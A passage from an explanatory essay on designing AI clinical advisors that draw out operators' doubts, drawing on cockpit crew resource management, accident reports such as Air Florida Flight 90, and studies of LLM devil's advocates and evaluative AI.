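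In their own experiment, 35 trauma clinicians decided under time pressure whether injured children in simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many had already formed a view, so they used it as a check. An emergency advisor that waits to give its recommendation can sometimes get the benefit of a first answer without stopping anyone to ask for it.

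In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams designing a new product made better decisions when a chatbot gave them crucial information in the first half of the discussion than in the second. An advisor can therefore show a new laboratory result immediately and hold back its recommendation until the operator has answered its question.

None of these studies compared different times for asking about doubts. They measured diagnoses, treatments and predictions, so the following rule is an inference from them. The rule depends on how much time the operator has and whether the operator is likely to know something the advisor does not.

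| Task | Time available | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, such as severe bleeding or a collision warning in flight | Seconds | Show the recommendation at once, with one button for objecting. Ask for details afterwards. |
| Care of a patient whom the operator has examined or spoken to | A minute or more | Ask for a rating of unease and a provisional plan. Run the model without them, show its recommendation, and ask again. |
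| Reading a file or image that the advisor also has, where tests show the advisor is more accurate | A minute or more | Show a plain recommendation with the case, and ask for doubts beside it. |
| Rare decision with high stakes, such as a major operation | Hours or days | Have the operator and the model each record an answer and reasons before either receives the other's. Then go through the disagreements. |

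Trainees are an exception to the advice about files and images. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* argues that trainees should form their own diagnosis before consulting AI. The paper presents no new data, but a trainee who always sees the AI's answer first gets little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

The change between a nurse's ratings before and after the recommendation is also informative. If the nurse reports no unease before it and strong unease afterward, the unease is probably about the recommendation itself. If the unease disappears afterward, the nurse may have learned something reassuring or may have anchored on the advisor. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it should not treat the doubt as withdrawn.

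## Making doubts safe to voice: what cockpits teach

Asking operators for their doubts at the right time achieves little if they expect that answering will embarrass them, get them into trouble or change nothing. Airlines have worked on this problem since the late 1970s, because investigators kept finding crashes in which one pilot had made a mistake and another had failed to correct it. Airlines had to add new practices to get junior pilots to object, because the checklist, the best-known cockpit procedure, only confirms that pilots have done what they already know they should do.

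### What a checklist catches and what it misses

Two pilots usually run a checklist by challenge-and-response. One reads out an item, and the other looks at the switch or gauge and answers with its actual setting. In AVweb's transcript of Air Florida Flight 90, the first officer (the co-pilot) calls "Anti-skid?" and the captain answers "On". The pilot reading the checklist compares the answer with the required one and moves on only if they match. "Okay" should not count as an answer, because a pilot can say it without looking. For many checklists, the pilots have already set the controls from memory, so the procedure is a second check.

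This checklist procedure doesn't invite dissent, because it covers only the items someone wrote in advance and has no item for "this takeoff is a bad idea". An advisor that asks a nurse to confirm the patient's name, weight and allergies has the same limitation, since the nurse can answer every item correctly and still think the drug is wrong.

Challenge-and-response can also miss the errors it is meant to catch. Flight 90 crashed after leaving Washington in heavy snow on 13 January 1982. About 20 minutes before takeoff, the first officer called "anti-ice", the item for the system that keeps ice out of the engines, and the captain answered "off". The system should have been on, but neither pilot remarked on the answer. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, the captain replied without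 hesitation or any discussion of the weather. The NTSB counted the failure to use the system among the causes of the crash.

Pilots can easily run a checklist by rote. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit's spare seat. He noted 899 deviations from procedure, 194 of them in the use of checklists. Two habits accounted for nearly half of the checklist deviations. Some pilots set each control only when its item came up, so the checklist no longer gave them a second look. Others answered without looking at the item. The counts are rough because Berman had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. Pilots performed the great majority of items correctly, but they caught or discussed only 18% of the 899 deviations.

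These lapses rarely matter, because the control is nearly always in the right position anyway. But an earlier presentation, *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008), counted 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and the checklist did not catch it.

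### Two crews that spoke up

Flight 90's takeoff went wrong because ice had blocked a pressure sensor in each engine. The gauges showed full takeoff power when the engines were producing much less. The first officer was flying, and as the plane gathered speed he said, "God, look at that thing, that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said it was not right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty", meaning they had reached 80 knots. The first officer disagreed once more, then said "maybe it is", and finally, "I don't know." The plane left the ground, barely climbed and struck a bridge over the Potomac. Seventy-eight people died, four of them in vehicles on the bridge.

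The NTSB calculated that the crew could still have stopped on the runway at 120 knots. It concluded that the first officer had "clearly expressed" his doubt but that his comments "were not assertive". Both descriptions fit, because he said several times that something was wrong but never said that they should stop.

People who had flown with him said he would not hesitate to speak up if he knew something specific was wrong. On this takeoff he had nothing specific. Both engines gave similar readings, so he could not point to one faulty gauge, and he had only a few seconds to work out what the readings meant. The NTSB thought an odd reading that nobody can explain was enough to justify stopping "without further analysis", since the crew can work out the problem once the plane is at a standstill. NASA's managers did the opposite with the Challenger engineers, requiring them to prove their doubts.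 The NTSB's standard makes sense when little is lost by stopping, as is the case early in a takeoff.

In the second accident, a crew member did have a specific reason. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem and had the cabin prepared for an emergency landing. When he mentioned taking another 15 minutes, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain carried on, and about a quarter of an hour later the engines began to stop. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) quotes an exchange near the end of the transcript in which the captain says they can't reach a nearby airport and the first officer answers, "We can't make anything." The plane crashed, and ten people died.

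In its 1979 report, the NTSB blamed the captain for not responding properly to the fuel state or to his crew's advice about it. It also found that the other two crew members had failed either to grasp how serious the shortage was or to "successfully communicate their concern to the captain". The flight engineer had given a reason and a time, which is more than the Air Florida first officer could offer. But both men described a problem without telling their captains what to do about it.

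### Why junior pilots hint or keep quiet

Both flights are among the 37 accidents in the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers 1978 to 1990 and includes only accidents for which the NTSB had faulted the crew. In 31 of them, at least one crew member failed to catch or challenge someone else's error. There were 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers. In 53 of the 70, the NTSB had identified the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

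The records behind these figures could not show whether a pilot had noticed the error and said nothing or had never noticed it, so the figures are not a reliable measure of silence, although people often cite them as one. The review also had no comparison group of safe flights. The captain was flying, with the first officer monitoring, in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, which suggests that rank matters. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from this, since captains may choose to fly the harder legs.

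Of the 70 errors that went unchallenged, 28 were tactical decisions, and in 20 of those the captain failed to act, for example by not breaking off a bad approach. Such errors are awkward to challenge because questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a wrong switch setting is plainly wrong. There may also be no clear moment to object, so a first officer waits, hoping that the captain is about to act. Even a poorly worded question from an advisor could help, because it gives the operator a definite moment to speak.

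On the normal flights Berman watched, monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, and monitoring first officers caught 12.1%. Captains usually have more experience, so they may have both noticed more and found it easier to speak up. Dismukes and Berman point out that monitoring pilots also face pressure to stay quiet, because repeatedly mentioning small deviations can make the cockpit tense.

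When first officers do speak, they tend to be indirect. The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu gave 157 American airline pilots eight written incidents and asked exactly what they would say to correct the other pilot. *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer's report on the project, sorts the replies by directness. When the plane was heading for a storm, for example, a pilot could give a command ("Turn 30° right"), state an obligation the crew shared ("I think we need to deviate right about now"), or hint at the problem on the radar ("That return at 25 miles looks mean"). Captains mostly used commands and first officers mostly used hints. Both became more direct when the risk was high, but hints remained the first officers' most common choice. The gap between captains and first officers was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries, where one group of first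 officers switched mainly to commands when the danger was serious.

Hints can be a reasonable choice. In a follow-up, 63 pilots rated how effective each kind of wording would be if the other pilot used it on them. They rated commands lower than hints, suggestions or statements of a shared obligation, and they preferred any wording that also stated a problem or a goal. "We need to turn right, there's a storm ahead" should therefore work better than either half alone. These ratings are opinions about written examples, and a busy captain may miss a hint that seems clear on paper.

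Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they had wanted to raise a safety problem. According to the summary of *Silence that may kill* (2012), they said they had kept quiet in half of these cases, despite decades of training meant to prevent it. A blog post, *Speaking Up?* (2017), gives the results by rank. Captains reported speaking up 87% of the time, flight attendants 58%, first officers 31% and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28%. First officers most often kept quiet for fear of damaging their relationship with the captain, and flight attendants for fear of punishment. People may misremember how often they kept quiet, but the differences between ranks are large.

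### Training crews to object

Crew resource management, or CRM, is training in how to use all the people and information available to a crew, rather than leaving everything to the captain. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979, and airlines began to adopt it in the early 1980s. Pilots study it in a classroom, practise it as a full crew in a simulator and then discuss video of what they did. The NTSB cites a warning from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that the improvement in attitudes tends to disappear unless pilots repeat the training.

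Some CRM practices are for the person in charge. Before a flight, a captain may tell the crew, in one version quoted in *Speaking Up?*, "if I'm screwing up, I want you to say something". This takes little effort, and a small experiment in surgery suggests that such invitations work. In 2014, Maria Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation in which the surgeon made a mistake. The surgeon had encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others. Of the encouraged students, 82% challenged the mistake, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones. No group had a neutral surgeon, so the discouragement may explain as much of the gap as the encouragement does.

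The rest of CRM's answer to silence is for the junior person. Graded assertiveness is a ladder of increasingly direct statements, so that a first officer can begin politely without staying polite for too long. A common version, by the airline captain Robert Besco, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose that Dr. Parker has accepted the advisor's full dose of blood thinners and a nurse is uneasy about it. The nurse could say:

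1. Probe: "Did the full dose take the old stomach bleed into account?"
2. Alert: "I'm worried that this dose could start another bleed."
3. Challenge: "I don't think we should give it until we've checked with the pharmacist."
4. Emergency: "Stop. Don't give that drug."

On this ladder, the Air Florida first officer got as far as an alert. The ladder assumes the speaker has a specific problem to name. A nurse with only a bad feeling can still use it ("I'm uneasy about this dose and I can't say why"), but has less to add at each step.

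Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot who challenges the other about an unsafe situation twice and gets no adequate response takes over the controls. The rule also covers a pilot who has silently become incapacitated. A major advantage is that the junior pilot doesn't have to decide whether overruling a captain is justified, because the airline has already decided. In hospitals, where a nurse usually can't take over from a surgeon, the equivalent is to raise the concern twice and then go to someone more senior.

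Objecting also takes practice. The NTSB suggested that during simulator sessions the flying pilot should sometimes make a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot has something to challenge. A hospital could do the same with an AI advisor by including wrong recommendations in training cases, so that nurses practise telling it that it is wrong.

### Does it prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown directly that CRM reduces accidents. Airline crashes are too rare for a trial to detect an effect, and they became rarer over the same decades for many other reasons, including more reliable engines and better warning systems. Researchers can measure how the training affects the people who take it, though. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large positive effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

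A US government audit, sometimes taken as further support for CRM training, suggests that better teamwork might have prevented some accidents, but not that training produces better teamwork. The GAO examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly in about 15 of them.

Noort and colleagues studied cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, marking every remark in which a crew member raised a hazard and how the others responded. Crews had raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In 33, the others repeatedly ignored or dismissed what they said. On Kalitta Flight 808, for example, the flight engineer twice warned about low airspeed while the others were looking for a light on the ground, before the plane stalled and crashed.

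This study and the survey in which crew members said they kept quiet half the time count different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Noort and colleagues counted a crew as having spoken up if anyone made a single remark such as "lot of birds here", even if somebody kept quiet about a more important problem. People may also speak more readily when they can see that they are in danger. The study covered only accidents, leaving out flights on which someone spoke up, the captain listened and everyone landed safely, so we can't use the recordings to estimate how often speaking up works.

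Junior crew members raised fewer hazards when their colleagues listened badly, although listening explained less than 5% of the variation. After about 1981, when crew resource management (CRM) training began, crews listened better but devoted a smaller share of their remarks to hazards. The drop could mean that the training failed, or that first officers had less need to repeat themselves because captains responded at once. The changes appeared only in national cultures that put less weight on hierarchy, and airlines introduced CRM at different times, so these trends are weak evidence about the training's effects.

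The recordings matter to designers of AI advisors mainly because they shift attention from the speaker to the listener. An advisor that collects doubts but does nothing visible with them repeats the captain's mistake on Flight 90.

### Speaking up to a machine

The reasons aircrew gave for keeping quiet suggest that operators still have something to fear when they voice doubts to an AI advisor, even though it has no rank and can't take offence or hold a grudge. Operators are also entitled to reject its advice, whereas a first officer usually can't reject a captain's orders. The percentages below are from *Speaking Up?*, and the last column is an inference from them.

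| Reason for silence | First officers | Flight attendants | With an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging a relationship | 43% | 42% | Mostly disappears, unless a colleague has already accepted the recommendation |
| Futility | 33% | 51% | Remains if nothing visible follows from a doubt |
| A negative label | 29% | 6% | Remains if managers count the doubts that turned out to be wrong |
| Punishment | 23% | 81% | Remains if managers can see who objected |
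| Time pressure | 11% | 13% | Remains, and every question adds to it |

An AI advisor can even make punishment more likely, because it keeps a record of the doubts typed into it, while a remark in a cockpit or corridor usually leaves nothing for a manager to read. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his logbook after he had been right. Aviation has reduced the risk of punishment partly through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, under which the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Before operators answer an AI advisor, they need to know who will see what they say.

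An advisor's reputation for accuracy can also silence people, and the more accurate it is, the stronger the effect. Suppose that the advisor is wrong in one case out of 20, and that a nurse's doubt has a likelihood ratio of 3, about the same as in Riga and in Spanish general practice. The doubt raises the chance that the advisor is wrong from 5% to about 14% (odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19), so the advisor is still probably right. Sensible nurses who think they should object only if they're more likely to be right than the computer will therefore say nothing. The employer makes this worse if it has promoted the system as better than its staff. Operators need to hear that even useful doubts are usually false alarms, and that the hospital wants to know about them anyway.

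How the advisor replies matters as much as how it asks. A language model can answer any worry with a fluent defence of its recommendation, which may feel to an operator much like a captain saying "Yes it is". Replying "You're right, let's reduce the dose" would be sycophantic if the model had no new reason to change the recommendation. A better reply acknowledges the doubt without judging whether it is correct: "I have recorded that you are uneasy about this dose. The recommendation did not use the nursing notes." The detail about the notes may help explain the operator's unease.

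There is little direct research on speaking up to AI. In 2023, Bienefeld and colleagues observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses who worked with an AI system in simulated cases. In the better-performing teams, getting information from the AI was associated with more speaking up, whereas getting it from human colleagues was associated with less. Perhaps people find it easier to raise a question when the information comes from a machine. But the study was observational, and good teams may simply consult the AI more and talk more.

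Aviation regulators differ on how far to treat AI as a member of the crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance includes a category for human-AI teaming. At its most demanding level, the pilot and the system share an understanding of the situation and adjust their plans together. The FAA prefers to treat AI as a tool, and its roadmap from the same year warns against personifying it. This choice could affect whether pilots voice doubts. Pilots may discuss a problem more freely with something that behaves like a colleague, but they may also defer to it as they would to a senior colleague. Crew resource management (CRM) evolved for people, who can sense tension and be held responsible, so designers should borrow its procedures without assuming that its social effects will carry over.

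The cockpit's division of roles is worth borrowing. When an advisor recommends and a nurse checks, the nurse is in the monitoring pilot's position, where people catch few errors. Where time allows, the nurse or doctor can make the plan and the advisor can check it, since a consultant's seniority won't stop software from flagging a small discrepancy.

### Wording the question

Small changes in wording can greatly change what people say. In 2007, John Heritage, Jeffrey Robinson and colleagues studied 20 American family doctors whose patients had listed their concerns on a form before the visit. Patients often left without mentioning some of them. The researchers had half the doctors ask, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" and the other half ask the same question with "something" instead of "anything". "Something" eliminated 78% of cases of unmet concerns compared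 with the doctors' usual visits, while "anything" made no significant difference. Visits did not become longer.

The word "any" tends to suggest that the expected answer is no, which is a reason to be wary of "Any concerns?" as an advisor's on-screen prompt. But the patients knew what was worrying them and had already written it down. An operator with a vague doubt may need more help than a one-word change to the question.

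None of the wordings below has had a test on an AI advisor. The support for them comes from cockpits and clinics.

| Weak | Stronger | What supports the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Any concerns?" | "What here does not fit this patient?" | Heritage and colleagues' result on "any". It also asks about a specific case, as the interviewers of neonatal nurses did. |
| "Allergies checked?" | "Which drugs is this patient allergic to?" | Challenge-and-response requires the actual setting, and pilots sometimes answer without looking. |
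| "Give a reason for rejecting this dose." | "Does something seem wrong, even if you can't say what?" | The NTSB's view that noticing something is not right is enough to stop a takeoff. |
| "You may override this recommendation." | "This recommendation did not use the nursing notes. What do you know that could change it?" | The captain's briefing and the experiment with medical students. |
| "Nurse has flagged a concern." (to the doctor) | "The nurse thinks we need to recheck this dose because of an earlier bleed." | Pilots' preference for a shared obligation together with a stated problem. |

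The question "What here does not fit?" presupposes that something doesn't fit, so a conscientious nurse may search until something turns up, much as people can always explain an imagined failure. The answer "nothing" should therefore be as quick to give as any other. Nurses will also soon lose patience with an advisor that asks all of them this question about every dose. For routine recommendations, "Does something seem wrong, even if you can't say what?" is probably better, because the nurse can honestly answer yes or no without inventing a misfit.

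## Having the machine argue against its own recommendation

An advisor could also supply a doubt instead of asking for one. After recommending the full dose of blood thinners, it could add a paragraph on why that might be a mistake. Dr. Parker would not have to put anything into words or risk annoying anyone.

A doubt supplied by the machine is weaker evidence than one drawn out of an operator. Operators' doubts can help because they occur more often when something is wrong. A program that objects to every recommendation does so whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so the mere fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives Parker no evidence of an error. Only the content of the objection can help, and that comes from the same record as the recommendation. The objection can identify something in the record that the recommendation handled badly, but it can't include what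 the patient told only Parker. At best, it reminds Parker of that remark or makes it easier for Parker to disagree.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against a proposal, regardless of its own view. In 1990, the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled laboratory experiments on the technique and found that people made better decisions when an expert's recommendation came with a critique than when it came alone. The designer of an AI advisor faces a similar choice about whether to include a critique.

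The tone of the critique affects how well people decide. In *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995), Valacich and Schwenk gave people written critiques that were either objective or emotional and "carping". Objective critiques led to better decisions. Groups that met in person and read the carping version considered the fewest alternatives and reached the worst solutions, but needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree.

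The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how her group tested this. Participants considered a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low payment. In some groups another person argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of critic gave the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

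An assigned critic seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a further experiment, which measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. Sincere dissent did better than three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to believe the opposite.

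An advisor that argues against its own recommendation is like the advocate known to believe the opposite, because Parker has just read what it recommends. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This may matter less for checkable facts, since Parker can look up a kidney test whether or not the program that mentioned it "believes" anything.

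### A language model that argues with a group

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a first attempt to test a language model in this role. In the study, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw that of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then predicted again, with the majority deciding for the group.

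The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of RiskComp's training data. In the cases the groups saw, RiskComp was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

A control group had no devil's advocate. The other groups had one of four versions, all running on GPT-3.5. The advocate argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority of the group. In each case, it either posted only three short critiques at the start or took part throughout, replying whenever someone gave reasons for the position it opposed.

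Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than the control group. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which would be six or seven percentage points on a case that half to two-thirds of groups get right. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047, with four versions tested), and no version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. Arguing against the majority made no clear difference.

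The gain came mostly on the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. The advocate did not reliably help groups assess the kinds missing from RiskComp's training data, where they needed help most. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate might have done better with information about that data. One critique included the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but the group had no way to find out.

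Groups that argued with the most effective advocate wrote about 200 more words per discussion than the control groups. They also rated their own performance the lowest of any condition, and found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than the control groups did. A hospital that judged such a tool by asking staff whether they liked it might therefore drop the only version that worked.

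### Objecting to every answer

In a second experiment, reported in *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the devil's advocate always argued against the user's answer. The experiment asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People were right about 80% of the time without help, and the AI was right either 90% or 65% of the time.

Participants answered first, and then the AI responded. As a recommender, it gave its answer with an explanation. As an analyzer, it showed evidence for and against each category. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's answer, even when its own answer was the same, and marked one other category to consider. The researchers counted errors as over-reliance when the AI was wrong and as under-reliance when it was right.

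| Role | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Highest final accuracy | Most over-reliance |
| Analyzer | Less accurate than with the recommender | Highest final accuracy, but significantly better only than the devil's advocate |
| Devil's advocate | Less over-reliance than with the analyzer, more under-reliance than with the recommender | Less over-reliance than with the recommender, but less accurate than with the analyzer |

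In the devil's advocate groups, under-reliance could mean either keeping a wrong first answer or giving up a right one. Under-reliance was also higher with the devil's advocate when the AI was less accurate, and Ma and colleagues think this is probably because it made people question right answers. Each condition had only a little over 20 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

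Constant objections can do harm when people are usually right. If people are right in 80 cases out of 100, a program that always objects is wrong in those 80. Suppose its objections lead people to correct 30% of their 20 errors and abandon 10% of their 80 right answers. They gain 6 correct answers and lose 8. In general, if a share p of the original answers is right, objections increase the number of correct answers only if people correct errors at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which they abandon right answers, which is 4 times when p is 80%.

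When an advisor argues against its own recommendations, operators may give up right ones as well as wrong ones. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, routine counterarguments improve overall accuracy only if operators replace wrong recommendations with right decisions at more than 19 times the rate at which they give up right ones. The more accurate the advisor, the harder it is for routine counterarguments to help. Ma and colleagues suggest that the AI make a recommendation when it is confident and present only the evidence when it is not.

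### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Milder ways of making people doubt advice have the same problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some deliberately bad.

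One group saw the unaltered advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

| Form of advice | Logic: followed helpful advice | Logic: resisted unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: resisted unhelpful advice |
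|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

For the jars, any noticeable move towards the advice counts as following it. Leaving out the final answer made people resist unhelpful advice 28 percentage points more often, but also ignore helpful advice 24 points more often. If half the advice is helpful, people respond correctly about as often without the final answer (55%) as with plain advice (53%). If 90% of the advice is helpful, as a hospital would hope, they respond correctly much less often without the final answer (65%) than with plain advice (83%).

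The reminder to verify, the simplest of the changes, was the only one that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04, not corrected for the number of tests). But each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent warning. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had responded correctly.

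The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) also concludes that these interventions mostly reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Choosing what to show has worked better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short note for each fact about a person, explaining how it might support an AI's prediction of their income or risk of reoffending. Showing all the notes, or showing them one by one in random order, did not significantly improve decisions. The researchers then used earlier participants' reactions to train a program to choose which notes to show. It showed fewer notes, and people became more accurate and relied less on wrong predictions. These notes supported the prediction, so the experiment didn't test counterarguments, but it suggests that an advisor should not list every objection it can generate.

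### Speaking for a junior colleague

A counterargument could also help someone who already has a doubt but is afraid to voice it. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Everyone, especially the juniors, was more satisfied when an AI argued against the group's emerging view.

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee (2025) proposed going further by having the junior send an objection privately to the AI, which would rephrase it and post it as its own. Nobody else would know that a colleague disagreed, so the junior should feel safer.

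*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 96 people in 24 groups and found the opposite. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor, and juniors believed that the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, half the groups had an AI that only produced its own counterarguments, and half had one that also relayed messages the junior sent it privately. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

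| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Experience of the discussion | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors had expected the AI to give their opinions more weight, but then saw seniors disregard them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn, which came only once every eight messages. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

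Only 24 juniors took part, and the tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either version improves decisions. In both versions the seniors usually got their way. But the result agrees with Nemeth's. Sincere dissent is effective because a real person holds the opinion, and the AI hid that. If a nurse's doubt about Parker's patient reaches the doctor as one more machine-written caution, the doctor won't know that someone who has seen the patient is worried, which is the most useful fact about the doubt.

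An advisor can withhold the nurse's name without misrepresenting where the doubt came from, for example by telling the doctor, "Someone caring for this patient is uneasy about the dose." On a small ward the doctor may guess who it is, so the nurse should approve the exact wording before the advisor sends it.

Counterarguments that the AI wrote itself seem to have helped juniors in a different way. One junior said that because the AI also disagreed, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." An advisor's counterargument might similarly encourage a nurse to speak up, even if the argument is poor.

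### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller would drop the recommendation, so the machine would have nothing to argue against. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people rule out unlikely options and then shows evidence for and against whichever option they choose to examine. Parker could open "full dose", "reduced dose" or "no treatment" in any order.

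Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each fact supports an option:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact if the option is right) / P(fact if another option is right) ].

A fact's weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight near zero means the fact has little bearing on it. Weights can be added if the facts are independent. If they aren't, adding them counts the same evidence twice, as when two blood tests measure the same kidney problem.

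Le and colleagues tested the approach on lay people judging whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. People who saw the evidence on all three options made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They also failed slightly more often to use correct predictions. They concentrated more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to draw out private information.

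Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement in a preregistered experiment. Lay people used 20 facts about each of four individuals to estimate whether that person earned more than the median income. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, they had to press a button to see the evidence for or against, and they made little use of it. Le and colleagues had displayed the evidence automatically, which may explain part of the difference in results, though the tasks were also different. Operators who control what they see may end up seeing none of the evidence. Parker, for example, is unlikely to open three lists of it on a busy ward.

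*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) builds on the idea with a tool that uses images of skin lesions to show evidence for and against different diagnoses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) ranks the options and links them to arguments for and against them, which the user can contest. A nurse who knows that the patient has stopped eating could contest an argument that assumes normal meals, without having to reject the whole plan. But the nurse has to know which argument is wrong, so this does little for a doubt the nurse can't give a reason for.

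### Talked out of a right answer

The main objection to all these designs is that a language model can argue as persuasively against a correct recommendation as against a wrong one. Operators may then abandon right answers, as some of Ma and colleagues' participants may have done. They may also rely on the machine's objections instead of raising their own doubts. Operators who read three machine-written objections and find them weak could feel that the case has been properly reviewed, even though nobody has asked what they noticed themselves.

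Groups in Chiang and colleagues' study discussed cases at greater length with the advocate and made more accurate decisions, so it did not replace their discussion. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will disengage, at least for groups of lay people. The finding is less reassuring about private information, because everyone read the same profile and nobody had seen the defendant.

Designers can also limit the harm by showing counterarguments only when the advisor is uncertain or the operator seems too trusting, and by restricting them to facts the operator can check. Asking for the operator's doubt first, which is a form of cognitive forcing, at least preserves a record of what the operator thought before reading the machine's argument. Even with these measures, a counterargument's persuasiveness is not evidence that it is true. The evidence is too weak to justify adding a counterargument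 to every recommendation without first testing the practice in the setting where people will use it.

### One case, screen by screen

Suppose Parker's advisor uses counterarguments sparingly and has flagged the case of the 75-year-old with the small clot. The details and figures here are invented.

1. The first screen shows the patient's record and asks for a rating of unease about the patient, from 0 to 4, and a provisional plan. Parker enters 2 and "no treatment, watch closely".
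2. The second screen shows "Full dose recommended" and asks, "How uneasy are you about giving this dose?" Parker enters 3 and leaves the box for reasons empty.
3. The third screen shows one counterargument.
4. The fourth screen asks, "What do you know about this patient that is not in the record?" Parker remembers the patient's bad experience with blood thinners and types it in.
5. The fifth screen puts Parker's plan, the recommendation, the counterargument and the new fact side by side, and asks for a final decision and another rating.

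The value of the third screen depends on what it contains. Suppose it reads, "This patient has bled before, and bleeding on blood thinners can be fatal. Are you sure the full dose is safe?" The warning is true but uninformative. Parker knows about the earlier bleed, and the advisor has already taken it into account. The same warning would appear for every patient with an earlier bleed who gets this recommendation, whether the dose is right or wrong, so its weight of evidence is zero. It is still likely to be persuasive, because it seems to confirm Parker's unease.

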